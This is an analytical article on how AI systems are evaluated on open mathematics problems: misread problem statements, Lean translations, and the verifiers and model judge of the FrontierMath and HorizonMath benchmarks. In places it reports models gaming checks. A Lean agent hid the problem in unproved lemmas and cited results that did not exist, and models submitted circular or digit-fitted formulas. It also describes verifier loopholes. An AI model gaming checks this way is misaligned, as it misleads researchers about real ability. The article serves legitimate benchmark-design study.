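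Completeness has several definitions too. In a common one, a set of positive integers is complete if every sufficiently large integer is a sum of different members. A strongly complete set remains complete after the removal of any finite number of members. The powers of 2 are complete, since every positive integer has a binary form, but they are not strongly complete, because every sum is even once 1 is removed. If a problem asks for a strongly complete set with some property that the powers of 2 have, a solver who assumes the weaker definition can answer it immediately. (The two versions of Problem 124 differ in a similar way.)

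When two definitions are in use, a solver cannot tell from general mathematical knowledge which one a problem uses. Context sometimes helps, for example when one definition would make the question trivial, but the Dirichlet version of Problem 28 still looks like a reasonable question. The results therefore show that Aletheia often failed to guess the website's definitions, but not how well it would have applied them if it had been given them.

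Some of the other misreadings came from mistakes or omissions on the website or in Erdős's own papers. These were harder to detect because the solver had interpreted the text correctly.

### Problem 75

Feng and colleagues describe one such case in detail: Problem 75, which is about infinite graphs. ℵ₀ (aleph-null) is the size of the set of whole numbers, and ℵ₁ is the next larger infinite size. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its vertices so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them.

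The problem on the website was to find a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ whose finite subgraphs all have large independent sets. More precisely, for every ε > 0, if n is large enough, every subgraph on n vertices must have an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) vertices.

Aletheia answered this with a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem gives a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any subgraph that needs k colours, for k ≥ 3, has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) vertices. For example, a subgraph on 65,536 vertices needs at most 7 colours, so at least one colour appears on 9,363 or more vertices, and these form an independent set. In general, a subgraph on n vertices has an independent set of at least n/(log₂ log₂ n + 3) vertices, which exceeds n^(1−ε) for large n.

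The website also gave a stronger version, in which the independent set must contain at least a fixed fraction of the n vertices. A different Google DeepMind model solved it with a shift graph. The vertices of a shift graph are pairs (x, y) of members of an ordered set, with x before y, and edges join each (x, y) to the pairs (y, z).

Any n vertices of a shift graph include an independent set of at least n/4 vertices. If each member of the ordered set is put at random into group 1 or group 2, each pair has a one in four chance of having its first member in group 1 and its second in group 2. Some division therefore gives at least n/4 of the n pairs this property. No edge joins two of these pairs, because the member they share would be second in one pair and first in the other, and so would have to be in both groups.

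The model's proof that this graph has chromatic number ℵ₁ contained an invalid step. The researchers repaired it by assuming the continuum hypothesis, which states that there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers. They then found essentially the same proof in a 1982 paper by Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi. They could not easily tell from the model's logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or reproduced it from its training data.

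Outside experts then pointed out that the website had misstated the problem by leaving out the requirement that the graph have ℵ₁ vertices. This is the smallest number of vertices that a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ can have, because a graph never needs more colours than it has vertices.

The shift graph in the solution has more than ℵ₁ vertices. A part of it with only ℵ₁ vertices would not solve the problem, because ℵ₀ colours are enough for any such part. The part involves at most ℵ₁ members of the ordered set, and there are at least ℵ₁ infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, so each member can have its own sequence. The colour of a pair (x, y) can then be the first position where the sequences of x and y differ, together with x's digit there. The pairs (x, y) and (y, z) cannot have the same colour, because x and y would then have the same digit at a position where they differ. There are only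 ℵ₀ positions, so there are only ℵ₀ colours. The model's solution uses the same colouring with longer sequences to show that its graph needs no more than ℵ₁ colours.

Erdős stated the problem correctly in the 1982 paper and in one of two papers from 1995, but the other 1995 paper omitted the condition on the number of vertices. The website copied that version accurately. When explaining the correction, Feng and colleagues mistakenly apply the condition to the subgraph H, which has only n vertices, but their corrected statement of the problem applies it to the whole graph.

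### Trivial problems and different problems

Feng and colleagues say that misreadings often, but not always, led to trivial solutions. The misworded version of Problem 75, for example, was still a substantial problem. Google DeepMind's library of Lean statements contains misreadings that made a problem trivial and others that did not. *Formal Conjectures* explains how the library's maintainers corrected them.

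Problem 128 asks whether a graph G on n vertices must contain a triangle if every induced subgraph on at least n/2 vertices has more than n²/50 edges. An induced subgraph keeps all the edges of G between the chosen vertices. The website had left out the word "induced", although Erdős's 1993 paper included it. An ordinary subgraph may omit any of the edges, so every graph has a subgraph on all n vertices with no edges. Without the word "induced", no graph meets the condition and the statement is vacuously true.

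Problem 918 asks for a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number at most ℵ₀. Here ℵ₂ is the next size after ℵ₁. A 1969 paper by Erdős omits the words "at most", and no such graph exists if the number must be exactly ℵ₀. When ℵ₀ colours are enough for ℵ₁ vertices, some colour appears on ℵ₁ of them, and the subgraph on those vertices needs only one colour. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean, found a trivial solution to the version about induced subgraphs, and users of the website found one for ordinary subgraphs.

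Another example is Problem 58 on Ben Green's list of open problems. The question is whether, for any two sets A and B of integers between 1 and N with at least N^0.49 members each, some member of A and some member of B have a composite sum. Green meant this for all sufficiently large N, as is usual in number theory. If N = 1 is allowed, A and B can both be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

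| Problem | Literal wording or first reading | Intended wording | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős 128 | Every subgraph | Every induced subgraph | Vacuously true |
| Erdős 918 | Chromatic number ℵ₀ | Chromatic number at most ℵ₀ | No such graph, by a short argument |
| Green 58 | Every N | Every sufficiently large N | False for N = 1 |
| Erdős 75, stronger version | Any number of vertices | ℵ₁ vertices | A different, substantial problem |
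| Green 57 | Real-valued functions | Complex-valued functions | A different, substantial problem |
| Erdős 741, first part | Natural density | Possibly upper or lower density | Different problems with different answers |

A solver might notice the trivial cases. If a solution works only for N = 1, or if no object meets a condition, the problem statement is probably missing a word. The cases in the last three rows are harder to detect because their proofs require real work.

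Faulty wording does not always make a problem easier. The library's maintainers checked 100 randomly chosen statements of results that were already solved or served as tests, and found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems and at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. At most two allowed a trivial shortcut. Because the statements were not chosen for a solver's success with them, the contrast with Aletheia's results supports the view that easy misreadings are overrepresented among successful answers.

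### The same problems in Lean

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their Lean agent on the 353 available statements of Erdős problems in February 2026, two months after the Aletheia test. The agent often moved the main difficulty of a problem into an unproved lemma that restated the problem, or relied on supposedly established results that did not exist. Lean rejects invalid proofs, so none of these attempts could pass as a proof, and the run had no counterpart to Aletheia's 137 flawed answers.

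Lean cannot confirm that a statement has its intended meaning, so experts on the team compared each solved statement with the original problem. The nine solutions are those that passed this check, and they are comparable to Aletheia's 13 meaningfully correct answers, not to its 63 technically correct ones. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine statements come from only seven problems, and they count four of these as unambiguously resolved. Of the other three, one depended on the meaning of "density", one was only partly solved, and the agent proved only a variant of the third.

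Feng and colleagues write that formal verification cannot help with misinterpreted problems or missed literature. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a system for translating research papers into Lean, claims, by contrast, that a complete Lean proof closes the gap between technically and meaningfully correct answers. However, the system receives a file with the exact statements to be proved as well as the paper, so someone has already chosen the intended version.

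Lean helps in a more limited way, because the two kinds of convolution need different definitions and a reader can see from the statement which one the solver used. In a prose proof, the choice may become clear only halfway through the argument.

Translation into Lean also introduces errors of its own. By late 2026 the library's maintainers had corrected 291 faulty statements:

| Cause | Number |
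|---|---|
| The translation left out or changed something in the source | 140 |
| The translator misunderstood how Lean represents an object or operation | 103 |
| The source relied on an implicit convention | 23 |
| The wording had changed as authors copied it | 15 |
| The translator misunderstood Lean's syntax | 9 |
| The original problem was wrong | 1 |

Only 8% of the library's errors came from implicit conventions, whereas ambiguous definitions caused most of Aletheia's misreadings. The figures are not directly comparable, because the library's contributors had to write everything in Lean and could look up the definitions on Bloom's website, while Aletheia worked in prose.

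Errors in translation can have the same effect as a missing convention. One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial also has a coefficient of 0 for every power of x above its degree. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true.

### The meaning of "density" in Problem 741

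For the first part of Problem 741, about splitting a set in two, Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent found that the answer is no for natural density and yes for upper density. These results are compatible because natural density is a limit that may not exist. Suppose A is the counterexample for natural density. By the result for upper density, one can split A so that the sums from each part have positive upper density. If both sets of sums had a natural density, it would equal the upper density and so be positive, and A would not be a counterexample. At least one of the two sets therefore has no natural density. The counterexample depends on this limit not existing, which is probably not the difficulty Erdős had in mind.

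Tsoukalas and colleagues changed the wording to "upper density" and count the problem as solved. The upper-density result is a reasonable answer, but they chose upper density over lower density after the agent's first proof. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741* now has a separate Lean statement for each kind of density. It gives the answer for lower density as "True", while Adamczewski and Bloom describe that case as open.

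A summary table in Tsoukalas and colleagues' paper misstates the second part of the problem. The task is to find a set whose sums of two members include every large integer, but where, however one splits the set into two parts, the sums from the two parts do not both have bounded gaps. In the table, the sums must instead have bounded gaps for every split. No set can satisfy this, because a part with only one member produces only one sum.

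### Ways to catch a misreading

The Lean projects have since adopted several methods that supply definitions to a solver or flag suspicious statements. For their 492 conjectures about integer sequences, Tsoukalas and colleagues required the agent to derive the first few terms of each sequence from its definition. The agent then proved 44 of the conjectures. A manual review found that all 44 statements were correct, but this is only limited evidence that the other 448 are. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses the same 492 conjectures to compare language models. It did not recheck the statements and reports that some are probably wrong.

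The library's maintainers encourage contributors to add short tests to every new definition, and the library now contains 2,144 test statements. A test for the definition of polynomials with odd coefficients could have required a proof that x + 1 qualifies, which would have exposed the mistake. The maintainers also run AlphaProof on new statements to look for unexpectedly easy proofs or disproofs. They use Gemini and other tools to compare the Lean statements with their sources and flag differences for people to review.

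These methods do not test how models interpret problems. One could measure the effect of the missing definitions by running Aletheia on the same problems with and without the explanations from Bloom's website and counting the misreadings each time. One could also ask the model which definitions it used and whether its solution seemed too easy. It would be useful to count the correct answers that the model wrongly flagged as too easy, since many genuine solutions to Erdős problems have also been short.

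### How Bloom chose the statements for FrontierMath Erdős

The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark fixes one reading of each problem in advance. Bloom required that each problem's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. This excluded many obscure problems, which are more likely to contain unnoticed mistakes.

Problem 138 shows Bloom's preference for the hardest reading. It concerns the van der Waerden number W(k), the smallest N such that every two-colouring of the integers from 1 to N contains k equally spaced integers of the same colour. Erdős asked whether the difference W(k + 1) − W(k) tends to infinity, and Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent had already proved that it does. Adamczewski and Bloom instead use his question of whether the kth root of W(k) tends to infinity, which would mean that W(k) grows faster than any exponential function. They include only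 the first part of each of Problems 208 and 812.

The Hadwiger–Nelson problem did not fit the benchmark's format, which requires a model to prove or disprove a statement. It asks how many colours are needed to colour the points of the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate statement for each number. Another problem is split into two statements, which brings the total to 68 statements from 65 problems.

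Fifty of the statements came from Google DeepMind's library, and Bloom chose among the versions there. An AI system translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom reviewed each one. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark with Bloom, cautions in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain. The benchmark's checker accepts a proof only if the statement and all the definitions behind it are identical to the originals. This prevents a model from changing the problem, but it cannot correct a mistake in the original statement.

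In the benchmark run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 statements, from Problems 74 and 126. Problem 74, which resembles Problem 75, asks whether, for every function f that tends to infinity, there is a graph with infinite chromatic number in which any subgraph on n vertices can be made bipartite by deleting at most f(n) edges. A graph is bipartite if it needs at most two colours. GPT-6 Astra proved that the answer is no, because if f grows slowly enough, every graph with this deletion property, finite or infinite, needs at most three colours. Adding a forgotten condition on the graph, such as a limit on its number of vertices, could not undo this result, because the proof covers every such graph. The solution to the stronger version of Problem 75 was more vulnerable because it was a single example, which the missing condition excluded.

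## Benchmarks of unsolved problems checked by program

FrontierMath Erdős accepts only Lean proofs. Epoch AI's other benchmark of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, instead requires explicit objects or algorithms, and a program written for each problem checks them. The program may accept an answer that doesn't settle the intended question (a false acceptance) or reject a correct answer (a false rejection).

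Open Problems started as a pilot with 14 problems and had 50 by 31 July 2026, according to Epoch AI's log of changes. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviewed them. Each problem has a verifier and a prompt that specifies the exact form of the answer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that staff test the verifiers on variants with known solutions and also review the code, partly with AI models. Tests on solved variants mainly guard against false rejections. Catching false acceptances also requires testing the verifier on wrong answers, including degenerate ones.

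Some verifiers check the requested object completely. Others run a submitted algorithm on a hidden set of test cases, or accept strong numerical evidence without a proof. In its pilot announcement, *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI warned of "verifier misspecification", in which a verifier accepts an answer that does not achieve the broader goal the mathematician had in mind. It promised to report such cases and repair the verifiers where possible.

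A few problems need no nontriviality condition. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The size is fixed, and two identical rows would agree everywhere, so there is no small or degenerate answer to exclude. In August 2026 Epoch provisionally marked this problem as solved by AI, after a report that credited three people and Anthropic's model Claude.

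### Three solutions in place of infinitely many

A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation for which one wants integer solutions. To measure the size of such an equation, Bogdan and Tetiana Grechuk replace every variable by 2, make every coefficient positive and add up the terms. For example, z² + y²z + x³ − 2 = 0 has size 4 + 8 + 8 + 2 = 22. In Epoch AI's *Solve the finiteness problem for all equations of size H ≤ 24*, they describe how they worked upwards from the smallest equations, with help from users of the website MathOverflow, to determine which ones have infinitely many solutions. Nine equations up to size 24 remain unsettled. All have the form

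z² + (y² + a)z + P(x) = 0,

where a is an integer and P is a cubic polynomial. Numerical experiments and heuristic arguments make the Grechuks more than 99.9% confident that all nine have infinitely many solutions, but nobody has a proof.

A simple program cannot check a prose proof, so the prompt in Epoch AI's *Finiteness Problem for Diophantine Equations* requires three integer solutions to each of nine equations. The three values of x must differ, and each must satisfy |x| > 10⁵⁰. Epoch counts the problem as solved only when all nine equations are solved.

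Requiring different x values matters because solutions come in groups with the same x. Since y appears only as y², changing the sign of y gives another solution. For fixed x and y, the equation is quadratic in z, and its two roots add up to −(y² + a), so if one root is an integer, the other is too. The equation of size 22, for example, has the solutions (0, 1, 1), (0, −1, 1), (0, 1, −2) and (0, −1, −2). If the prompt required only distinct solutions, a solver who found one large solution could usually derive the other two immediately.

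The original question also concerns different values of x. The equation can be written as z(z + y² + a) = −P(x), so z must divide P(x). When P(x) is not zero, it has finitely many divisors, so each x belongs to finitely many solutions. None of the nine polynomials has an integer root, so infinitely many solutions would require infinitely many values of x. The slightly smaller equation z² + y²z + x³ − 1 = 0 trivially has infinitely many solutions, because it holds for x = 1, z = 0 and every y. A prompt that required only that some variable be large would accept those solutions with large y.

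The threshold of 10⁵⁰ makes plain search hopeless. For a given x, a solver could factor P(x), try each divisor as z and test whether −z − a − P(x)/z is a perfect square. When x is near 10⁵⁰, P(x) is near 10¹⁵⁰, so the number being tested usually has at least 75 digits. Fewer than one in 10³⁷ numbers of that size is a perfect square. A formula or recurrence for infinitely many solutions would soon produce three that are large enough.

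The Grechuks looked for such formulas themselves. If substituting polynomials in t for x, y and z makes an equation true for every t, and the polynomials are not all constant, the equation has infinitely many solutions. Constant polynomials would give only a single solution. Their write-up gives a similar rule for polynomials in two variables u and v: if the resulting equation has infinitely many solutions (u, v), so does the original. This rule needs the stronger condition that the pairs (u, v) give infinitely many different values of the original variables. For example, setting x = y = u in x² + y² = 0 gives 2u² = 0. The pairs (0, v) solve this for every v, but they all give x = y = 0, the only solution of the original equation.

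Three large solutions do not prove that there are infinitely many, so the check could in principle accept an answer from someone who has not solved the problem. The Grechuks consider this unlikely because they are about 99% confident that settling all nine equations requires a new method. The check could also fail to credit a valid proof that infinitely many solutions exist if the proof did not show how to find one, because the solver would have nothing to submit. GPT-5.2 Pro failed on the nine equations and on the warm-up, z² + y²z + x³ + 2 = 0, which has a known solution.

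### A curve with more than 642 points

Epoch AI's *Many Rational Points on a Genus-2 Curve* requires a polynomial f of degree 6 with integer coefficients such that y² = f(x) has more than 642 solutions in rational numbers. Noam Elkies and Michael Stoll set the record of 642 in 2008. If f is squarefree, meaning it has no repeated factor, the curve has genus 2 and, by a theorem of Gerd Faltings, finitely many such solutions.

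Without the word "squarefree", the problem is trivial. The polynomial (x³ + 1)² has degree 6, and y² = (x³ + 1)² has the solution y = x³ + 1 for every rational x, so a solver could quickly list 643 solutions. Excluding perfect squares would not be enough, because x⁶ + x⁴ = x⁴(x² + 1) is not a perfect square but has a repeated root at 0. Substituting y = x²w reduces y² = x⁶ + x⁴ to w² = x² + 1, which has infinitely many rational solutions. One is x = 3/4 and w = 5/4, which gives y = 45/64. A verifier can exclude all such polynomials by testing whether f and its derivative have a common factor.

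The prompt also requires the coefficient of x⁶ to be nonzero, so that f has degree exactly 6. Otherwise, a solver could set six of the seven coefficients to zero and submit f(x) = x. This polynomial is squarefree, but y² = x has the solution (t², t) for every rational t.

Exact rational arithmetic removes the kind of loophole that AlphaEvolve found in the polygon problem. Two roots of f may be extremely close together, but f is still squarefree as long as its roots are distinct, and the program can check exactly whether each submitted point satisfies the equation.

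The prompt has no explicit rule against listing a point twice. A verifier that checked only the length of the list would accept the 2008 curve with one point repeated. One that compared the entries as text would count the same point twice if its x-coordinate appeared once as 1/2 and once as 2/4. The verifier therefore has to reduce each fraction to lowest terms before counting the distinct pairs. It also has to add any points at infinity, which the prompt excludes from the list. There are two of these when the coefficient of x⁶ is a perfect square, and otherwise none.

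### Nontriviality conditions in the prompts

The same kind of condition appears throughout the benchmark, usually as one or two technical words:

| Problem | Condition | What the condition excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Small Diophantine equations | Absolute value of x above 10⁵⁰ | Solutions that a plain search can find |
| Small Diophantine equations | Different x in each solution | Several solutions derived from one |
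| Many points on a genus-2 curve | f squarefree | y² = (x³ + 1)² |
| Many points on a genus-2 curve | Degree exactly 6 | y² = x |
| Torsion point on a genus-2 curve | Prime order of at least 31 | Elements of order 2, which are easy to construct |
| Large hypergraphs | No isolated vertices | Any number of vertices with no edges |
| Surface with many singular points | Picard number 1 | Surfaces built from polygons with many corners |
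| Unknotting number one | The knot is not the unknot | The unknot itself |

Each genus-2 curve has an associated group whose elements correspond to pairs of points on the curve. The order of an element is the smallest number of copies of it that add up to zero. Epoch AI's *A Genus 2 Curve over the Rationals with a Rational Torsion Point* requires an element whose order is a prime of at least 31. A program that checks only whether 31 copies add up to zero would also accept the zero element, whose order is 1.

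Here the answer format itself excludes the zero element. The solver describes a pair of points by a quadratic polynomial u, whose roots are the two x-coordinates, and a polynomial v of degree at most 1, which gives y at each root. The zero element corresponds to pairs of the form (x, y) and (x, −y). Since v gives only one y for each x, y would have to be 0, and the format would then require f to have a double root, which the squarefree condition rules out. The prompt illustrates the format with an element of order 2, which exists whenever f has a quadratic factor with rational coefficients.

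A hypergraph is like a graph, but its edges can join any number of vertices. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* asks for hypergraphs with as many vertices as possible that contain no "partition" larger than n. A partition of size n consists of n vertices and a choice of edges such that each of those vertices lies in exactly one chosen edge. A hypergraph without edges contains no partition of positive size, however many vertices it has, so the problem forbids isolated vertices. The solver submits only a list of edges, which leaves no way to list an isolated vertex. However, a verifier that took the highest label as the number of vertices would count any labels the solver skipped as vertices, even though they lie in no edge.

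The hypergraph prompt is less precise about the required improvement. The solver must beat a known bound by a constant factor c greater than 1, and the improvement must hold at n = 15, where the known bound is 43 vertices. Over a finite range of n, "some factor greater than 1" is a very weak requirement. The known bound at n = 100 is 416, so adding one vertex for every n up to 100 would improve the bound by a factor of at least 417/416, even if the gain became negligible for large n. The verifier therefore needs a specific target.

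The condition in the knot problem is part of the definition of unknotting number one. Epoch AI's *Find an algorithm to determine if a knot has unknotting number one* lists two separate requirements, that the knot is not the unknot (a plain loop) and that changing one crossing in some diagram of it gives the unknot. Without the first requirement, the unknot would qualify, because a plain loop with one twist has a single crossing and remains unknotted when that crossing changes.

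### Correct answers that a verifier could miss

On 31 July 2026 Epoch removed the knot and surface problems because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". The prompts show several ways this could happen.

The knot problem is to find an algorithm that works for every knot, and no one knows whether one exists. The verifier described in Epoch AI's *Deciding Unknotting Number One* runs a submitted algorithm on 300 diagrams with at most 100 crossings, with a total time limit of one hour, an average of 12 seconds per diagram. A correct but slow algorithm would fail, even though a proof that any such algorithm exists would be a major result. An algorithm that doesn't work for every knot could also pass, because the test knots all have unknotting numbers of 0, 1 or 2 that are already known from an existing argument or from how the knot was constructed. Epoch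 acknowledged that an AI system might pass by combining many ad hoc methods and planned to respond with harder examples.

The surface problem is to find a klt del Pezzo surface with at least eight singular points in characteristic 3, where 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. "Klt" means that the surface's singularities are mild, and these surfaces are building blocks in the classification of algebraic surfaces. All known examples with Picard number 1, a measure of how simple a surface is, have at most seven singular points. The aim, however, is a construction that gives arbitrarily many. Epoch AI's *Surface with a High Number of Singularities* explains that Epoch would therefore respond to a successful answer by asking for more singular points, and would treat ten successes in a row as evidence of such a construction.

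A solver had to present the surface in one of three forms, called Methods A, B and C, and a correct surface in any other form would have failed. According to Epoch AI's *KLT del Pezzo Surface in Characteristic 3*, the known surface with seven singular points came from Method C. In June 2026 Epoch changed the prompt because the verifier could not yet handle Method C.

Method A could never have worked. It starts with a smooth surface Y, defined by two quadratic equations in four-dimensional projective space, and a symmetry that changes the signs of some of the five coordinates. It then forms a new surface by treating each point of Y and its image under the symmetry as one point. The singular points of the new surface come from the points of Y that the symmetry fixes. If the symmetry changes two or three signs, its fixed points in the projective space form a line and a plane. The two quadratic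 equations have at most two isolated common solutions on the line and four on the plane, so the new surface has at most six singular points. If the symmetry changes one or four signs, it fixes a whole curve on Y, which the prompt forbids.

Some correct answers may be too large for the verifier to check. On 16 September Epoch removed a problem about stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients, which are numbers from algebra and combinatorics, because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed. Other problems may have no answer of the requested kind. From very rough guesses about each problem, Epoch estimates that between 10% and 40% of the benchmark is unsolvable. For example, it may be impossible to beat the genus-2 record, because a widely studied conjecture implies that the number of points has a fixed maximum, which could be 642. A verifier cannot check a proof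 that no object exists, so Epoch relies on mathematicians to judge such a proof and then updates the benchmark.

### Valid answers of little interest

Epoch removed two other problems for reasons unrelated to false acceptances or rejections. It removed one in March 2026 because no solution would have been publishable in its own right, and the hypergraph problem on 31 July as not notable enough.

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had already obtained a valid answer to the hypergraph problem from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced it as the benchmark's first. Will Brian, who contributed the problem, called the solution exciting and planned to publish it. Three other models then each solved the problem at least once in four attempts. Epoch based its decision on the problem rather than the quality of the answer, and said that the problem would have missed the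 minimum standard whatever the solution contained. That standard requires that a problem be at least ten years old, that at least two independent teams have tried and failed to solve it, and that it have connections to broader questions.

The torsion problem shows that a model can answer even a good problem by searching, which makes the answer uninteresting as evidence of AI ability. On 30 July GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found a suitable curve in a public database that Edgar Costa and Timo Keller maintain. The curve satisfied every condition, and anyone who had computed its torsion subgroup would have recognised it as a new record. Epoch counts the problem as solved and now asks for an element of order 37. No nontriviality condition could have excluded the first answer, because the curve was not trivial.

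### Closed forms in HorizonMath

HorizonMath is a public benchmark of 113 problems, ten of which have known solutions and are included for calibration. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) release the verifiers along with the problems in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*. Some problems require constructing an object that no one has found, such as three mutually orthogonal 10-by-10 Latin squares, and others require improving on a published record.

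Like Epoch's problems, the records need conditions that exclude trivial answers. One task is to find seven rows of six integers so that all the positive differences within rows are distinct and the largest entry is at most 111. Each row must start at 0 and strictly increase. Without the requirement to increase, a row of zeros would qualify because it has no positive differences. Another task is to place 128 thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. The prompt fixes a different slope for each triangle, so a solver cannot stack 128 copies of the same one.

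Most of the problems ask for a closed form: an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only compute approximately. An example is the constant

I₀ = (4√2/π) ∫₀¹ (1 + √z)/(1 + z)³ · (2E(z) − (1 − z)K(z)) dz ≈ 1.77425,

where K and E are standard functions called complete elliptic integrals. The verifier compares an answer with a reference value, normally to 20 decimal digits. The trivial answer is to give the integral back. A program that evaluates it numerically agrees with the reference to any number of digits and adds no knowledge.

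Mathematicians do not generally agree on what counts as a closed form. Wang and colleagues allow finite expressions built from rational and algebraic numbers, familiar constants such as π and e, elementary functions, and any special function in mpmath, a Python library for high-precision arithmetic. They forbid numerical integration, infinite series, numerical root-finding and decimals presented as exact values. The definition therefore depends partly on which functions mpmath includes. If it had a function for I₀, only a rule against circular answers would keep the problem from being trivial.

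Special functions make such rules hard to apply. The sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … is by definition a value of a hypergeometric function, so answering a question about the sum with that value only changes the notation. If the question had defined the same number by an integral, the hypergeometric value could be a real discovery. HorizonMath's rules make this distinction, so whether an expression is acceptable can depend on how the problem defines the number.

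A solver can also fit a formula to the digits. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of whole numbers with up to ten digits each, so almost any number between 0 and 1 is within about 10⁻²⁰ of a fraction made from such a pair. A match to 20 digits is therefore strong evidence for a formula only if its freely chosen numbers have far fewer than 20 digits in total. To discourage fitting, the prompts show at most five significant figures of the target, but a model that can run programs could compute more.

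GPT-5.4 Pro found a formula for I₀ that meets this standard easily:

I₀ = Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π.

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The formula contains only a few small numbers and agrees with the integral to 140 digits. The paper also derives the formula, so this answer is more than a numerical conjecture.

### How reliable the model judge is

Because a restatement of the problem can pass the numerical comparison, a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, also checks each closed-form answer against a written list of eight prohibitions. It must reject circular identities, encoded decimals and coefficients that seem chosen to match digits; the instructions give √30261/26 as an example of such a coefficient. The model may accept an unproven formula if its coefficients are simple.

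The judge has a large effect on the results. Wang and colleagues counted the answers that passed a numerical check but broke the rules:

| Model | Rejected after a numerical match | Problems solved, out of 113 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 50 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 43 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 16 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6 | 3 |
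| GLM 5.1 | 5 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4 | 1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10 when run in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Without the judge, it could have scored as high as 60 and would have appeared far better than the same model outside Codex.

Wang and colleagues call the judge "extremely robust", but their argument for this is out of date. They say there can have been no false acceptances because only one new closed form, the one for I₀, has passed both checks, and a human expert confirmed it. In the same paper, they report three more accepted closed forms, all from GPT-5.6 Sol Max, and say that experts have verified these too. If so, the judge accepted none of the 147 unacceptable answers in the table, which is good evidence against frequent false acceptances.

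There is much less evidence about false rejections. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may reject valid answers with unusual constructions, but do not report checking the 147 rejections for such cases. A correct formula with strange-looking coefficients would be at particular risk of rejection, because the rules treat such coefficients as a sign of fitting.

Some of the published examples also raise a question about the numerical check. One rejected answer approximates the four-dimensional Watson integral, a constant from the theory of random walks, by adding π/104 to a hypergeometric term. The paper lists it among answers that passed the initial numerical screen, but the expression equals about 0.30986672 and the integral about 0.30986678, so they agree to only six significant figures. That is enough to match the value in the prompt, but a 20-digit comparison would have rejected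 the answer without a judge. If a looser screen produced the counts in the table, they overstate how many bad answers the full comparison would let through.

### A Ramsey bound that may be a false acceptance

The model judge does not protect the record-breaking problems from mistakes in their verifiers. One of these problems concerns the Ramsey number R(k, ℓ), the smallest N such that every red-and-blue colouring of the edges between N points contains k points joined entirely in red or ℓ points joined entirely in blue. HorizonMath credits GPT-5.4 Pro with lowering the base of the best upper bound for R(k, k) from 3.7992 to 3.6961. The certificate for this bound includes pairs of numbers x and y that must lie in a certain region. To test a pair, the validator checks that x^(−k) · y^(−ℓ) is at least a proven bound on R(k, ℓ), but only for ℓ ≤ k. Since R(k, ℓ) = R(ℓ, k), it accepts the pair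 if either order of x and y passes.

That appeal to symmetry makes sense only if the region consists of pairs for which the inequality holds for all k and ℓ, in which case both orders would have to pass. Near the end of its certificate, GPT-5.4 Pro's answer uses x of about 0.2275 and y of 0.9988. For ℓ = 200k, this pair would imply that R(k, ℓ) is at most about e^(1.72k), but a standard random colouring shows that it is at least about e^(1.97k). The pair therefore passes the validator but fails the inequality for large ℓ. Wang and colleagues report that domain experts verified all six new results, including this one. However, the certificate is invalid and the new bound is a false acceptance unless the underlying theorem needs the inequality only for ℓ up to k.

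### Verifiers or Lean

The sharpest criticism of both benchmarks comes from within Epoch's own circle. In their paper on FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom make four objections to checking objects by program:

- Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so they do not fit the format.
- Passing the check is often evidence, not proof.
- The result depends on verification code that someone wrote by hand for each problem, or on filters such as HorizonMath's judge.
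- The check works in one direction only, so a task is unsolvable if the object does not exist.

The removals in July support the third objection, and Epoch's own estimate of unsolvable problems supports the fourth. The second applies to some problems more than others. A Hadamard matrix or a genus-2 curve with 643 points would fully prove that such an object exists, but three solutions of a Diophantine equation or success on 300 knots would not settle the general question.

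Epoch gives three reasons for using verifiers. Some problems are hard to state in Lean, and even when a problem is easy to state, its solution may need concepts that the Lean library lacks. Epoch also wants to measure mathematical ability separately from the ability to write formal proofs, since no one can predict how much work formalising an unknown solution would take. Finally, Lean is still developing and may contain obscure bugs that an AI system could exploit.

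Adamczewski and Bloom largely concede the first two points. Their benchmark covers only conjectures that can be stated with existing definitions or short new ones, and a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it. They answer the third point with a checker that compiles each submission in isolation and then rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel, which blocks many known ways of cheating. A bug in the kernel or the checker could still let a false proof through.

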